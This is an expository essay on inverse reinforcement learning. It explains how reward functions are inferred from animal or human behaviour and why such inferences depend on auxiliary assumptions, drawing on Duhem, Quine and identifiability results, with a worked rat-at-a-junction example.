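# Auxiliary assumptions in testing reward functions inferred from behaviour

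## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, or to each action it can take there. The inferred numbers are ones that would make the agent's recorded behaviour a sensible way to collect reward. Engineers use IRL to teach robots from demonstrations. Biologists, neuroscientists and psychologists apply it to worms, mice and people, and offer the inferred function as an account of what the subject is seeking.

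A *reward hypothesis* is the claim that an agent's behaviour serves a particular reward function. To predict what the agent will do from this hypothesis, a researcher needs further premises, such as how patient the agent is and what it knows about its surroundings. Everything else the prediction depends on is an *auxiliary assumption*. IRL reverses this derivation, inferring the reward function from behaviour, so it depends on the same premises.

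### Rewards, policies and the value of an action

Most of this work describes the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has *states*, which are the situations the agent can be in, and *actions*, which are the choices available to it. The *environment dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and action ("Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier). The reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s, though some papers attach the reward to the state alone or to the state that follows. The *discount factor*, written g here and γ or β in most papers, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. At g = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives four steps from now is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

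A *policy* is the probability of each action in each state. An observer can estimate it by counting. Its link to the reward runs through the value of an action, Q(s, a), which is the discounted total of reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. These values satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + g · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

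The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P stands for the dynamics, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. For a task that ends after a few steps, one can solve the equation by hand, starting from the last step and working back.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and produces a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and infers a reward function. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the problem as taking a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function, plus a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and finding the reward function that best explains those trajectories.

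In practice, the reward function that "best explains" behaviour is usually the one with the highest likelihood, meaning the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. The researcher starts from a candidate reward function, computes the action values that follow from it, converts those values into choice probabilities, and works out how probable the recorded choices would have been. The researcher then adjusts the candidate slightly and repeats the calculation until no change improves the fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL alongside its counterpart in economics, which uses the same two loops. The outer loop searches over reward functions, and the inner loop solves the whole decision problem again for each candidate. Most of the auxiliary assumptions enter in the inner loop, because computing an action's value requires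 specifying the dynamics and a discount factor.

### Why look for a reward at all

Someone who only wants to reproduce behaviour does not need to infer a reward function. Behaviour cloning fits the policy directly, as a statistical map from states to actions, and requires no assumption that the actions serve a goal.

Ng and Russell (2000) were the first to state the IRL problem formally, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They proposed using IRL for apprenticeship, where a machine acquires a skill from an expert, and for "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system". These uses have very different standards of success. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features. A learner that accumulates the same discounted amount of each feature as the expert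 earns the same total reward, whatever the weights are, so it can imitate the expert successfully even if nobody has recovered the expert's reward. But a scientist who wants to know what an animal is pursuing does need to recover its reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that inferred preferences need only help the learner imitate the agent when the goal is imitation, but must match the agent's actual preferences when the goal is to understand its motives.

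A reward function is supposed to improve on a good description of behaviour mainly by predicting what happens in circumstances the data do not cover. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics under which it was recorded, with a reward, which can in principle carry over to new ones. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past behaviour alone gives little hint of what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and computed how people with those wants would buy and trade cars under other tax rates. An ethologist who uses an inferred reward to predict an animal's behaviour in a new arena likewise assumes that what the animal wants will stay the same.

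Researchers also infer reward functions in the hope of measuring something that no instrument registers. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, ask what an eye movement costs a person walking over rugged ground, and look to inverse methods to recover such costs from how the person walks and looks. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, similarly point out that tracking quantifies an animal's movements without revealing the objectives behind them. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and compares rewards inferred from mouse behaviour with dopamine measured in the brain, reporting a correlation of about 0.3. This comparison has little point unless the inferred reward represents something real in the animal.

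The idea behind inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is older than the name. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the inverse problem for linear systems in 1964, and by the late 1980s economists were estimating preferences from sequences of choices. Applications to animals came later. In 2018, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues applied IRL to worms on a temperature gradient (*Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*), and Pinsler, Maag and colleagues applied it to a flock of pigeons (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bird Flocking Behavior*). Both groups wanted to explain the behaviour. The same year, Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues used IRL to fill gaps in recorded animal tracks (*Can AI predict animal movements?*), where a wrong reward would not matter if the filled-in tracks were right.

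### What the researcher supplies

Trajectories alone do not determine a reward. The researcher also has to settle several other matters, usually before looking at the fit.

One is the *choice rule*, the assumed map from reward to policy, which many papers call the behavioural model. The simplest rule is exact optimality: the agent always takes an action of highest value. Real animals vary their choices in what looks like the same situation, so most applications use a noisy version, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. The usual formula is the softmax, or logistic, rule:

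P(a | s) = exp(b · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(b · Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. The number b is the agent's sensitivity to differences in value. At b = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as b grows its behaviour approaches exact optimality. With only two actions the rule takes a form that is easier to work with. The logarithm of the odds of choosing the first over the second equals b times the difference between their values:

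ln [P(first) / P(second)] = b · (Q(first) − Q(second))

Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation, two of the three rules that Skalse and Abate treat as standard, have this form. The third is exact optimality. In Boltzmann rationality, Q is the ordinary value defined above. In causal entropy maximisation, the agent also gains something from keeping its choices varied, which changes the value of states where it will have to choose again. The two rules give the same probabilities when the agent makes a single choice and the rest follows from it.

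The *reward features* are the properties of states and actions that the reward can depend on. The reward is commonly a weighted sum, r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a), where the researcher picks the features φ and the data determine the weights w. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known early application to helicopter flight that used 24 features to represent the pilot's preferences. A property that the researcher leaves out gets no weight, however much the agent cares about it.

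In what Arora and Doshi call classical IRL, the researcher fully knows the dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities. Other researchers estimate them from the recorded transitions.

Other assumptions concern time. Rawat and Rust note that researchers often treat the discount factor as known, and Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, add that its value is often chosen somewhat arbitrarily. Researchers must also specify the *planning horizon*, the number of future steps that the agent takes into account. Textbook treatments use an infinite horizon, which is mathematically convenient but a strong assumption to make about a worm.

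*Agent knowledge* is what the agent perceives and believes about its environment, which may differ from the facts. It is easy to overlook because the standard setup has no separate symbol for it. An ordinary MDP assumes that the agent sees the true state and plans with the true probabilities. Rothkopf and Hayhoe remark that this suits chess, where the whole state is visible on the board. An animal, however, has only noisy and ambiguous sensory measurements.

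### A rat at a junction

In a simple invented example with all of these ingredients, a rat stands at a junction between two feeding sites. The near site gives a reward of 1 after one step, and the far site gives a reward of f after four steps. The rat chooses a site, runs to it, eats, and returns to the junction for the next trial. Over many trials, it picks the near site 80% of the time. The unknown is f, what the food at the far site is worth to the rat.

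The value of going near is the reward of 1 discounted over one step, which is g. The value of going far is f discounted over four steps and multiplied by p, the chance the rat assigns to the far site paying at all: p·g⁴·f. The odds of near over far are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, so the logistic rule gives

ln 4 = b(g − p·g⁴·f)

and therefore

f = (g − ln 4 / b) / (p·g⁴).

The baseline values are b = 5, g = 0.9 and p = 1. Then ln 4 / b is 1.386 / 5 = 0.277, the numerator is 0.9 − 0.277 = 0.623, and the denominator is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so f = 0.623 / 0.656 = 0.95.

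On the baseline assumptions, the rat values the food at the two sites almost equally, even though it chose the near site four times as often as the far one. If it valued them exactly equally (f = 1), the same equation would still predict near choices on 77% of trials, so the extra delay accounts for nearly all of the preference.

| Quantity | Baseline | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of near choices | 80% | recorded |
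| Choice rule | logistic, with b = 5 | supplied |
| Reward features | food at each site, and nothing else | supplied |
| Reward at the near site | 1 | supplied |
| Environment dynamics | one step to the near site, four to the far; both always pay | supplied |
| Discount factor | g = 0.9 | supplied |
| Planning horizon | to the end of the trial | supplied |
| Agent knowledge | the rat knows the delays and is sure of the food (p = 1) | supplied |
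| Reward at the far site | f = 0.95 | estimated |

Only the last row is an estimate, because the rat's policy at the junction is a single number, the share of near choices, and one number can determine only one unknown. Larger problems have more choice points and so more numbers to fit, but they also have more unknowns.

Extra trials would only reduce sampling error. If the 80% came from 100 trials, the true share would probably lie between about 72% and 88%, and f between about 0.76 and 1.08. Ten thousand trials would make both ranges very narrow but would provide no information about b, g or p, because every trial poses the same choice with the same delays.

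Setting the near site's reward to 1 is an assumption that affects the result. Choices reveal only differences in value, so the researcher has to fix the value of something before calculating any other reward. Rawat and Rust call an option with a known reward an anchor, and warn that assuming one is "far from innocuous". If b were free to adjust in the junction example, the 1 would only set the unit, because doubling every reward and halving b leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. But b is fixed at 5. If the near site is really worth 2 on the scale where b = 5, the same 80% gives f = 2.32, which makes the far food 16% better than the near food instead of 5% worse.

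## The argument that a reward hypothesis is never tested alone

In the junction example, the researcher supplied seven of the nine rows in the table. If a prediction derived from such a table fails, at least one row is false, but it need not be the row about reward. Philosophers of science have argued over the general form of this problem for more than a century, starting with physics.

### Duhem and the missing bands

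The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of an early twentieth-century book, that a physicist can never test a hypothesis by itself. In one of his examples, Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a ray of polarised light is parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that if this were true, a polarised beam reflected from glass at 45° should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating dark and light bands. He set up the experiment, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

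Duhem objected that Wiener needed other assumptions besides Neumann's to derive the bands. Wiener had also assumed that light consists of simple periodic vibrations at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness, and that the darkening of a photographic plate also measures the brightness. Henri Poincaré showed that one can keep Neumann's assumption by taking potential energy as the measure of brightness instead. The missing bands therefore show that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Wiener could blame Neumann's assumption only by treating all the others as beyond doubt, and Duhem remarks that Wiener's conclusion is exactly as justified as his confidence in them.

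Standard IRL builds in Wiener's choice by changing only the reward when the fit is bad. It therefore treats every misfit as information about what the animal wants. A researcher can be only as confident in the estimate f = 0.95 as in the seven supplied rows.

Duhem thought that physiologists could test a hypothesis more easily than physicists. A physiologist who believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves carry the fibres for movement can cut one and see whether the animal loses movement but keeps sensation. But he conceded that a physiologist who reads a thermometer or a galvanometer relies on the physics behind it, and that the logical difference between the two sciences is small. Someone inferring an animal's reward relies on theory even more heavily, because the extra theory is about how the animal itself plans and what it knows.

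### Quine, and two kinds of underdetermination

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the claim from physics to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He wrote that our statements about the world are tested against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". He also argued, as Duhem had not, that anyone can hold any statement true "come what may" by making drastic enough changes to their other beliefs. A person who finds no brick houses on Elm Street can still believe they are there by supposing that they are hallucinating, or even by amending the laws of logic. But Quine thought that people rightly prefer simple revisions that disturb their other beliefs as little as possible.

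Quine also concluded that it is misleading to speak of the empirical content of a single statement. *Empirical content* here means the possible observations that a hypothesis, or a set of hypotheses, rules out. At first he thought the smallest unit with such content was the whole of science. Later he settled for a "critical semantic mass" of claims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. The smaller unit suits reward inference better, since the relevant assumptions would fit on a page.

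Duhem and Quine held different views, though many writers combine them into a single "Duhem–Quine thesis". Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem denied only that an experiment can conclusively falsify an isolated hypothesis, and that this does not mean one can always save the hypothesis. Ariew, in *Duhem thesis*, likewise complains that critics have attributed to Duhem formulations that suit Quine better.

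*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes holist from contrastive underdetermination. *Holist underdetermination* arises when a prediction fails and the failure does not show which of the jointly tested hypotheses is false. *Contrastive underdetermination* arises when rival hypotheses fit the same evidence equally well, and it does not require a failed prediction. For example, someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each could have bought eight apples and one orange, or six apples and two oranges.

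Both problems appear in Duhem's discussion of Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. Newton's particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, the wave theory implied the reverse, and Foucault found that light is slower in water. Duhem made the holist point that the fault might lie in some part of Newton's optics other than the particle hypothesis, such as its account of the forces that water exerts on the particles. He also made the contrastive point that rejecting the particle hypothesis would not establish that light is waves in a medium. Light might be something else, such as the electrical disturbance that James Clerk Maxwell had proposed.

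### The argument applied to rewards

For reward hypotheses, the argument has four steps:

1. A reward function alone entails no behaviour.
2. It entails behaviour only together with auxiliary assumptions.
3. A failed prediction therefore refutes only the conjunction of the reward hypothesis and those assumptions.
4. Some change to the auxiliary assumptions can always save the reward hypothesis.

The *weak thesis* consists of steps 1 to 3. In *Discussion on the D-Thesis*, Swanson divides Duhem's claim into three similar parts. The *strong thesis* adds step 4, which is Quine's "come what may" applied to rewards. One can accept the weak thesis and reject the strong one.

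The rat example illustrates step 1. Suppose we know that the far food is worth f = 0.95. On the baseline assumptions, the rat goes to the near site 80% of the time. With b = 0, it chooses at random and goes there half the time. If it has the two paths confused, it goes there only 20% of the time, because it ends up at the far site whenever it means to go to the near one. The reward function is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't rule out any of these outcomes by itself.

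Leplin, in *Contextual Falsification and Scientific Methodology*, objects to the general form of step 2, arguing that Duhem's thesis is either trivially true or unargued, depending on how one understands the claim that hypotheses need auxiliary assumptions. Whether or not this objection holds for science in general, the formula used here for reward inference gives no prediction for the share of near choices until f, b, g, p and the number of steps to each site all have values.

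Step 3 is elementary logic. If a reward hypothesis H and assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together entail an observation that does not occur, then at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false. A noisy choice rule complicates this slightly, because a model that only gives probabilities does not strictly exclude any finite run of choices. For such a model, "refutes" means that the recorded choices would be so improbable if H and all the assumptions were true that the researcher rejects the conjunction.

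### Saving a reward at the junction

Step 4 starts from a failed prediction. Suppose the researcher had assumed a planning horizon of three steps, keeping b = 5 and g = 0.9. The far food is four steps away, beyond what the rat considers, so going far has a value of zero. The logarithm of the odds of near over far is then 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. The odds are about 90 to 1, so the model predicts 99% near choices whatever f is.

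The rat went near only 80% of the time. Over 100 trials, 20 far choices where the model leads one to expect about one would turn up by chance less than once in a billion billion repetitions. The conjunction is false, and adjusting f cannot help because f has dropped out of the calculation. At least three repairs restore the fit:

| Repair | Change | Near choices predicted | Far food's value |
|---|---|---|---|
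| Longer horizon | four steps instead of three | 80% | f = 0.95 |
| Noisier choice | b = 1.54 instead of 5 | 80% | anything |
| New reward feature | cover one step down the far path, worth 0.69 | 80% | anything |

Lengthening the horizon preserves the hypothesis that the rat is running for food that it values almost equally at the two sites. But a researcher who wanted to keep the three-step horizon could instead assume that the rat's choices are noisier, or that it likes running under cover and so is not after food alone. This is a small example of Poincaré's manoeuvre, since all three explanations are compatible with the 80% but imply different things about what the rat wants.

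Their predictions also differ. If the researcher removed the food from the far site, near choices would rise to 99% under the longer-horizon model and stay the same under the other two. The Stanford entry distinguishes temporary underdetermination, which lasts only until more evidence comes in, from underdetermination that no possible evidence would end. The choice between these three repairs is temporarily underdetermined.

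Holist underdetermination is easily confused with two other reasons why behaviour may fail to settle a reward. The first, sampling error, shrinks with more trials, whereas even a million trials at the same junction would not rule out any of the three repairs. The second, *partial identifiability*, is the subject of Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper. It means that several reward functions yield the same policy even when every auxiliary assumption is correct. The 0.95 at the far site might be 0.95 for food, or 0.5 for food and 0.45 for a good hiding place beside it, and the rat would behave identically in either case. This is contrastive underdetermination among reward functions. It does not arise in the food-only table, because the other eight rows determine f exactly, but the holist problem remains, since one of those eight rows may be false.

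### Is there always a rescue, and is it reasonable?

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum attacked the strong thesis in 1960. As Ariew reports the argument, logic alone cannot guarantee that there is a revised, non-trivial set of assumptions that, together with the hypothesis, implies the unexpected observation. Someone would have to find such a set, and it may not exist. Grünbaum also offered a counterexample from geometry. Millman (1990), in *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses*, holds that the counterexample fails but agrees that the strong thesis is not reasonable.

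The junction example partly supports Grünbaum, because whether a reward hypothesis can be rescued depends on which assumptions are open to revision. With the four-step horizon and the other baseline values, the hypothesis that the far food is worth twice the near food (f = 2) predicts 11% near choices, rather than the observed 80%. Changing only b can't rescue it. Going far is worth more than going near, so any positive b gives a majority of far choices, and only a negative b, describing a rat that seeks out the worse option, would yield 80% near choices. The same is true for every f above 1.37. But if the discount factor can change, g = 0.66 gives the observed result. If the rat's beliefs can change, so does assuming that the rat thinks the far site provides food only 47% of the time.

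If every auxiliary assumption is open to revision, a reward hypothesis can always be rescued trivially by assuming that this rat goes to the near option 80% of the time whatever its rewards are. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that some choice rule will reconcile any reward function with any policy allows rules like this. But the reward then plays no part in deriving the behaviour, and Grünbaum required a non-trivial rescue to exclude such cases. The noisier-choice repair in the table has the same defect on a smaller scale, since it saves every value of f by making f irrelevant.

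Laudan takes the objection further in *Demystifying Underdetermination*. In one sense, a theory is "reconciled" with awkward evidence if the two are made logically compatible. A researcher can always do this easily, by withdrawing whichever assumption led to the failed prediction and putting nothing in its place. A researcher who withdrew the choice rule could keep any reward hypothesis, but could no longer derive any behaviour from it, including the behaviour that had seemed to support it. In a more demanding sense, the theory must help to entail what the researcher observed. Laudan finds that nobody has proved in general that non-trivial assumptions can always be found that let a theory do this. Even where they can be found, a defender of the theory must still show that adopting them would be rational. For Laudan, holding on to a theory is rational only if the reasons for it are at least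 as strong as the reasons for its known rivals. He opens the paper with Duhem's own remark that pure logic is not the only rule for our judgements.

By that standard, assuming that the rat doubts the far site is a poor way to save f = 2, because a rat that has found food there on hundreds of trials would have to believe that it is missing more than half the time. The steeper discount factor is harder to dismiss, because the researcher may have no evidence about how this rat discounts. Laudan's reply is only as strong as the independent evidence about the assumption in question. Bayesian methods quantify the same judgement by assigning blame partly according to how probable each assumption was beforehand.

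The Stanford entry recounts two well-known cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth should be, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Astronomers tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way by proposing another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist, and the error turned out to be in Newton's mechanics. The two proposals had the same form, so nobody could have told from that which was right, but astronomers could look for each planet with a telescope. Adding a fourth step to the rat's planning horizon is comparable if the researcher then tests the rat's planning in some other way.

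The Stanford entry replies on Quine's behalf that the rules of good reasoning to which Laudan appeals are themselves beliefs, and so are open to revision like any others. This matters for a general theory of knowledge, but much less for a rat at a junction, because researchers who disagree about its planning horizon don't usually disagree about what counts as good reasoning. Tulodziecki raises a more practical difficulty in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025). Tulodziecki agrees that merely entailing the evidence does not make a theory a serious rival. But in real scientific controversies, all the contenders tend to have virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power, so appealing to these virtues often doesn't decide between them. For example, the first two repairs in the table are similarly simple, since each changes a single number.

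### Mental images and the processes that use them

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s over whether people store visual images in a picture-like form or as abstract propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide between the two. A form of representation predicts nothing until one adds the processes that operate on it, so experiments can only test the form and the processes together.

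Anderson supported this with a proof. Let E be the process that turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, T a process that transforms one representation into another, and D the process that turns a representation into a response. Let h be a one-to-one translation from the original form of representation into a rival form. The rival system encodes each stimulus as h(E(S)), transforms representations by undoing h, applying T and applying h again, and responds by undoing h and applying D. Each h cancels against its inverse, so the rival system gives the same response as the original to every stimulus. The proof requires that the rival form preserve every distinction the original makes, and that the translation be computable in both directions. To match reaction times as well, the rival system must also perform its steps quickly enough.

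Anderson worked this out for an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture theory, a grid of filled and empty cells rotates in small steps until it is upright. In the propositional theory, a list describes the letter's lines and their angles to an axis, and those angles change in equally small steps. The two models go through corresponding states and give the same answers.

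The same construction works for rewards, with the reward function replacing the representation and the choice rule replacing the processes. If a reward function r is replaced with h(r), and the new choice rule undoes h before applying the old one, the policy stays the same. So if the choice rule is completely free, rewards have the kind of existence proof that Laudan found missing for science in general. Some of the resulting pairs are harmless, as when every reward is doubled and b is halved, while others are bizarre, as when the sign of every reward is reversed and the rat pursues the worst outcome.

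Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions and alleged five fallacies in the argument. Another objection is that the compensating processes could be absurdly roundabout. Anderson answered that the proof shows only that at least one set of processes exists, and that there may be simpler ones. In the letter experiment, the propositional system never has to rebuild the picture, because updating the angles is enough. This answer is persuasive for letters, but the existence of simple processes has to be shown again for each new case.

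Anderson thought such theories could still be tested, because many pairs of representation and process make false predictions, and refuting one pair refutes all its equivalents. Anderson also allowed that behavioural data might identify one theory if researchers could justify limits on the permissible processes, and that decisive physiological data could establish the form of representation. The comparison of inferred rewards with dopamine in mice is an attempt to use physiological evidence in this way.

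### "All science is like this"

A critic can accept the weak thesis and still see no special reason to distrust an inferred reward, if the thesis is equally true of genetics and astronomy. Geneticists, for example, cannot test a claim about what a gene does without assuming a good deal about how genes work and how to identify them. Even Laudan, a critic of underdetermination, grants for the sake of argument that single theories make no directly testable assertions.

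The argument is logically correct, but reward hypotheses differ from physical ones in where their auxiliary assumptions come from. Duhem notes that to test Newton's theory of gravitation, astronomers compared calculated disturbances in the planets' orbits with observed ones, and needed optics, the theory of gases and the theory of heat to correct their telescopes and allow for refraction in the air. People had tested those theories on lenses, gases and furnaces, where the results didn't depend on how planets attract each other, so astronomers who trusted them had a large body of unrelated evidence for doing so.

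Some assumptions in reward inference have this kind of backing. For example, the researcher can measure the two paths at the junction with a tape. Researchers make other assumptions to keep the problem solvable, like the infinite planning horizon, or because the calculation needs some number, as often happens with the discount factor. Researchers also sometimes estimate b from the same choices that are supposed to reveal the reward. At the junction, they would then have only one recorded number, the 80%, to determine two unknowns. It fits f = 0.2 with b = 1.8, f = 0.95 with b = 5, and f = 1.2 with b = 12.3.

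The contrast with optics is one of degree, because physicists have also relied on weakly supported assumptions. Poincaré could rescue Neumann's assumption because the use of kinetic energy as the measure of brightness was open to question. In the rat's case, though, it is easy to calculate how much such an assumption weakens the test. If separate evidence fixes b at 5, the hypothesis f = 0.2 predicts 98% near choices, and the recorded 80% counts heavily against it. The same hypothesis rules out only rates of 50% or less if b can take any positive value.

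## Why an unrestricted reward fits any behaviour

In the junction example, the reward had only one unknown, f, and most of the freedom was in the auxiliary assumptions. If instead every auxiliary assumption is fixed and correct, but the reward can take any value for any action in any state, then some reward function will perfectly reproduce almost any behaviour.

### A formula for every reward that fits

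The proof is shortest for causal entropy maximisation. Under this rule, the agent receives at each step its reward plus α times the entropy of its choice, −Σ π(a | s) · ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the policy. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The weight α corresponds to 1/b in the softmax rule.

Let V(s) be the largest discounted total of reward and entropy bonus that the agent can expect from state s onwards. Then

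Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + g · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

and the agent's best policy is a softmax of these values, which can be written as

π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α].

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = α · ln π(a | s) + V(s) − g · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

So any reward that produces the policy π has this form for some V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved the converse in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For any function V, the formula gives a reward for which π is the best policy and V is the value of each state. When this reward is substituted into the equation for Q, the terms in V(s′) cancel, leaving Q(s, a) = α · ln π(a | s) + V(s). V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the softmax of the remaining term is π.

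The policy carries no information about V. The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which leaves r(s, a) = α · ln π(a | s). This reward contains neither g nor P, so it reproduces the policy under every discount factor and all dynamics. In each state, the agent's average reward and its entropy bonus cancel, so no state is better than any other and the agent has no reason to look ahead. Rawat and Rust call this reward the "trivial estimator". A softmax agent with no entropy bonus also has a trivial reward, which is α · ln π minus its largest value in each state, so that the best action always has a reward of zero.

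The trivial reward is the logarithm of the policy, so the claim that an agent maximises *some* reward of this kind, plus entropy, has almost no empirical content. The claim excludes policies that give an action a probability of exactly zero, but no finite record can show that a probability is exactly zero. It also excludes behaviour that depends on more than the current state, such as an animal that becomes more likely to leave a place the longer it stays. But a researcher who notices this can add the time spent there to the description of the state, and the formula applies again. The perfect fit also doesn't support the auxiliary assumptions, since a researcher who assumes g = 0.5 and one who assumes g = 0.99 will fit the data equally well.

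Economists knew of the problem before the formula appeared in the IRL literature. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) wrote in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that little was known about the identification of such models except that they are generically not identified, a result they credited to Rust (1994).

### Two places, one policy

An agent moves between two places, A and B. At each step it can stay or switch, and both actions always succeed. It switches with probability 0.8 when in A and 0.2 when in B, so it spends most of its time in B. In this example, α = 1 and g = 0.9, with ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61.

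If V(A) and V(B) are both 0, the rewards equal these logarithms. If V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 2, the reward for switching is −0.22 + 0 − 0.9 × 2 = −2.02 in A and −1.61 + 2 − 0 = 0.39 in B.

| Reward for | V = (0, 0) | V = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| staying in A | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| switching from A to B | −0.22 | −2.02 |
| staying in B | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| switching from B to A | −1.61 | 0.39 |

Both columns produce the same 80% and 20%, but they suggest different motives. In the left column, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the right column, leaving B has the highest immediate reward, yet the agent seldom does it, and moving from A to B has the lowest, yet the agent usually does it when it can. It accepts that low reward because being in B is worth 2 more than being in A.

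The two rewards also predict different behaviour if the environment changes. Suppose the door out of A is now locked, and the agent knows that it will stay in A whichever action it chooses. Both actions then lead to the same future, so only their immediate rewards matter. The agent would still try the door on 80% of its steps in A under the reward in the left column, but on only 40% under the reward in the right column.

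### Differences that behaviour does not reveal

The best-known reward that explains nothing is zero everywhere, which makes it simpler than the trivial reward. Every policy is optimal under it, so an exactly optimal agent could do anything. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this degeneracy as a key issue. Ng and Russell addressed it by preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That preference is a further assumption. Rawat and Rust report a later proof that it amounts to expecting, before seeing any data, that rewards are sparse, with most of them at or near zero.

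The zero reward and the trivial reward fail in different ways. The zero reward is compatible with the behaviour only in Laudan's weak sense, because it does not help to entail the behaviour. Under a noisy choice rule it is incompatible, since it predicts that the agent will switch half the time in both places. The trivial reward entails the behaviour, but only because the researcher built it from that behaviour.

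Two kinds of change to a reward cannot be detected from behaviour under noisy optimality. One is *potential shaping*, which gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and adds g · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel in pairs. The g · Φ(s₁) gained on the first step offsets the discounted −g · Φ(s₁) on the next, and so on, so the total changes only by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng et al., 1999) showed that shaping preserves the optimal policy and that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to do so unless one knows more about the environment. The V terms in the exact-fit formula are potential shaping with Φ = −V, so the right column of the table is a shaped version of the left.

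The other kind is *redistribution over next states*, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defined for rewards that depend on where an action leads. If pressing a lever yields juice half the time, a reward of 1 for juice and 0 for nothing has the same average as a reward of 3 for juice and −2 for nothing. An animal that considers only the average reward behaves the same way under both, although the second reward describes a strong dislike of getting no juice. The reward for an outcome that never occurs can take any value without changing behaviour. If no predator can enter the arena, the animal's behaviour there does not reveal how bad it would be to meet one.

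Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states (Theorem 45). The same is true for causal entropy maximisation (Theorem 46). Both results apply when the discount factor, the dynamics and the amount of noise are fixed.

Behaviour reveals less about the reward when the agent is exactly optimal than when it is noisy, because a noisy agent's mistakes show how much it prefers one action to another. By Theorem 47, the researcher can assign any value to each state and then set the rewards so that optimal actions attain this value on average and all others fall short by any amount. For an agent that always switches in A and always stays in B, the researcher could give those two actions a reward of 0 and the other two −0.001, or −1,000.

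More recent work has confirmed the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour identifies state-action rewards only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite problems to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, and adds that rewards can also differ freely on events with zero probability under the agent's policy.

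Skalse and Abate's Corollary 48 shows that the inferred reward and the true one rank all policies in the same order if the data come from a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising agent and the researcher has the right discount factor and dynamics. This is because shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, and redistribution doesn't change it. Optimising whichever reward the method picks, in the same environment, therefore works as well as optimising the true one. The guarantee is weaker if the agent is exactly optimal. The inferred and true rewards then have the same optimal policies, but except in the very simplest environment, some rewards share those policies and rank the others differently.

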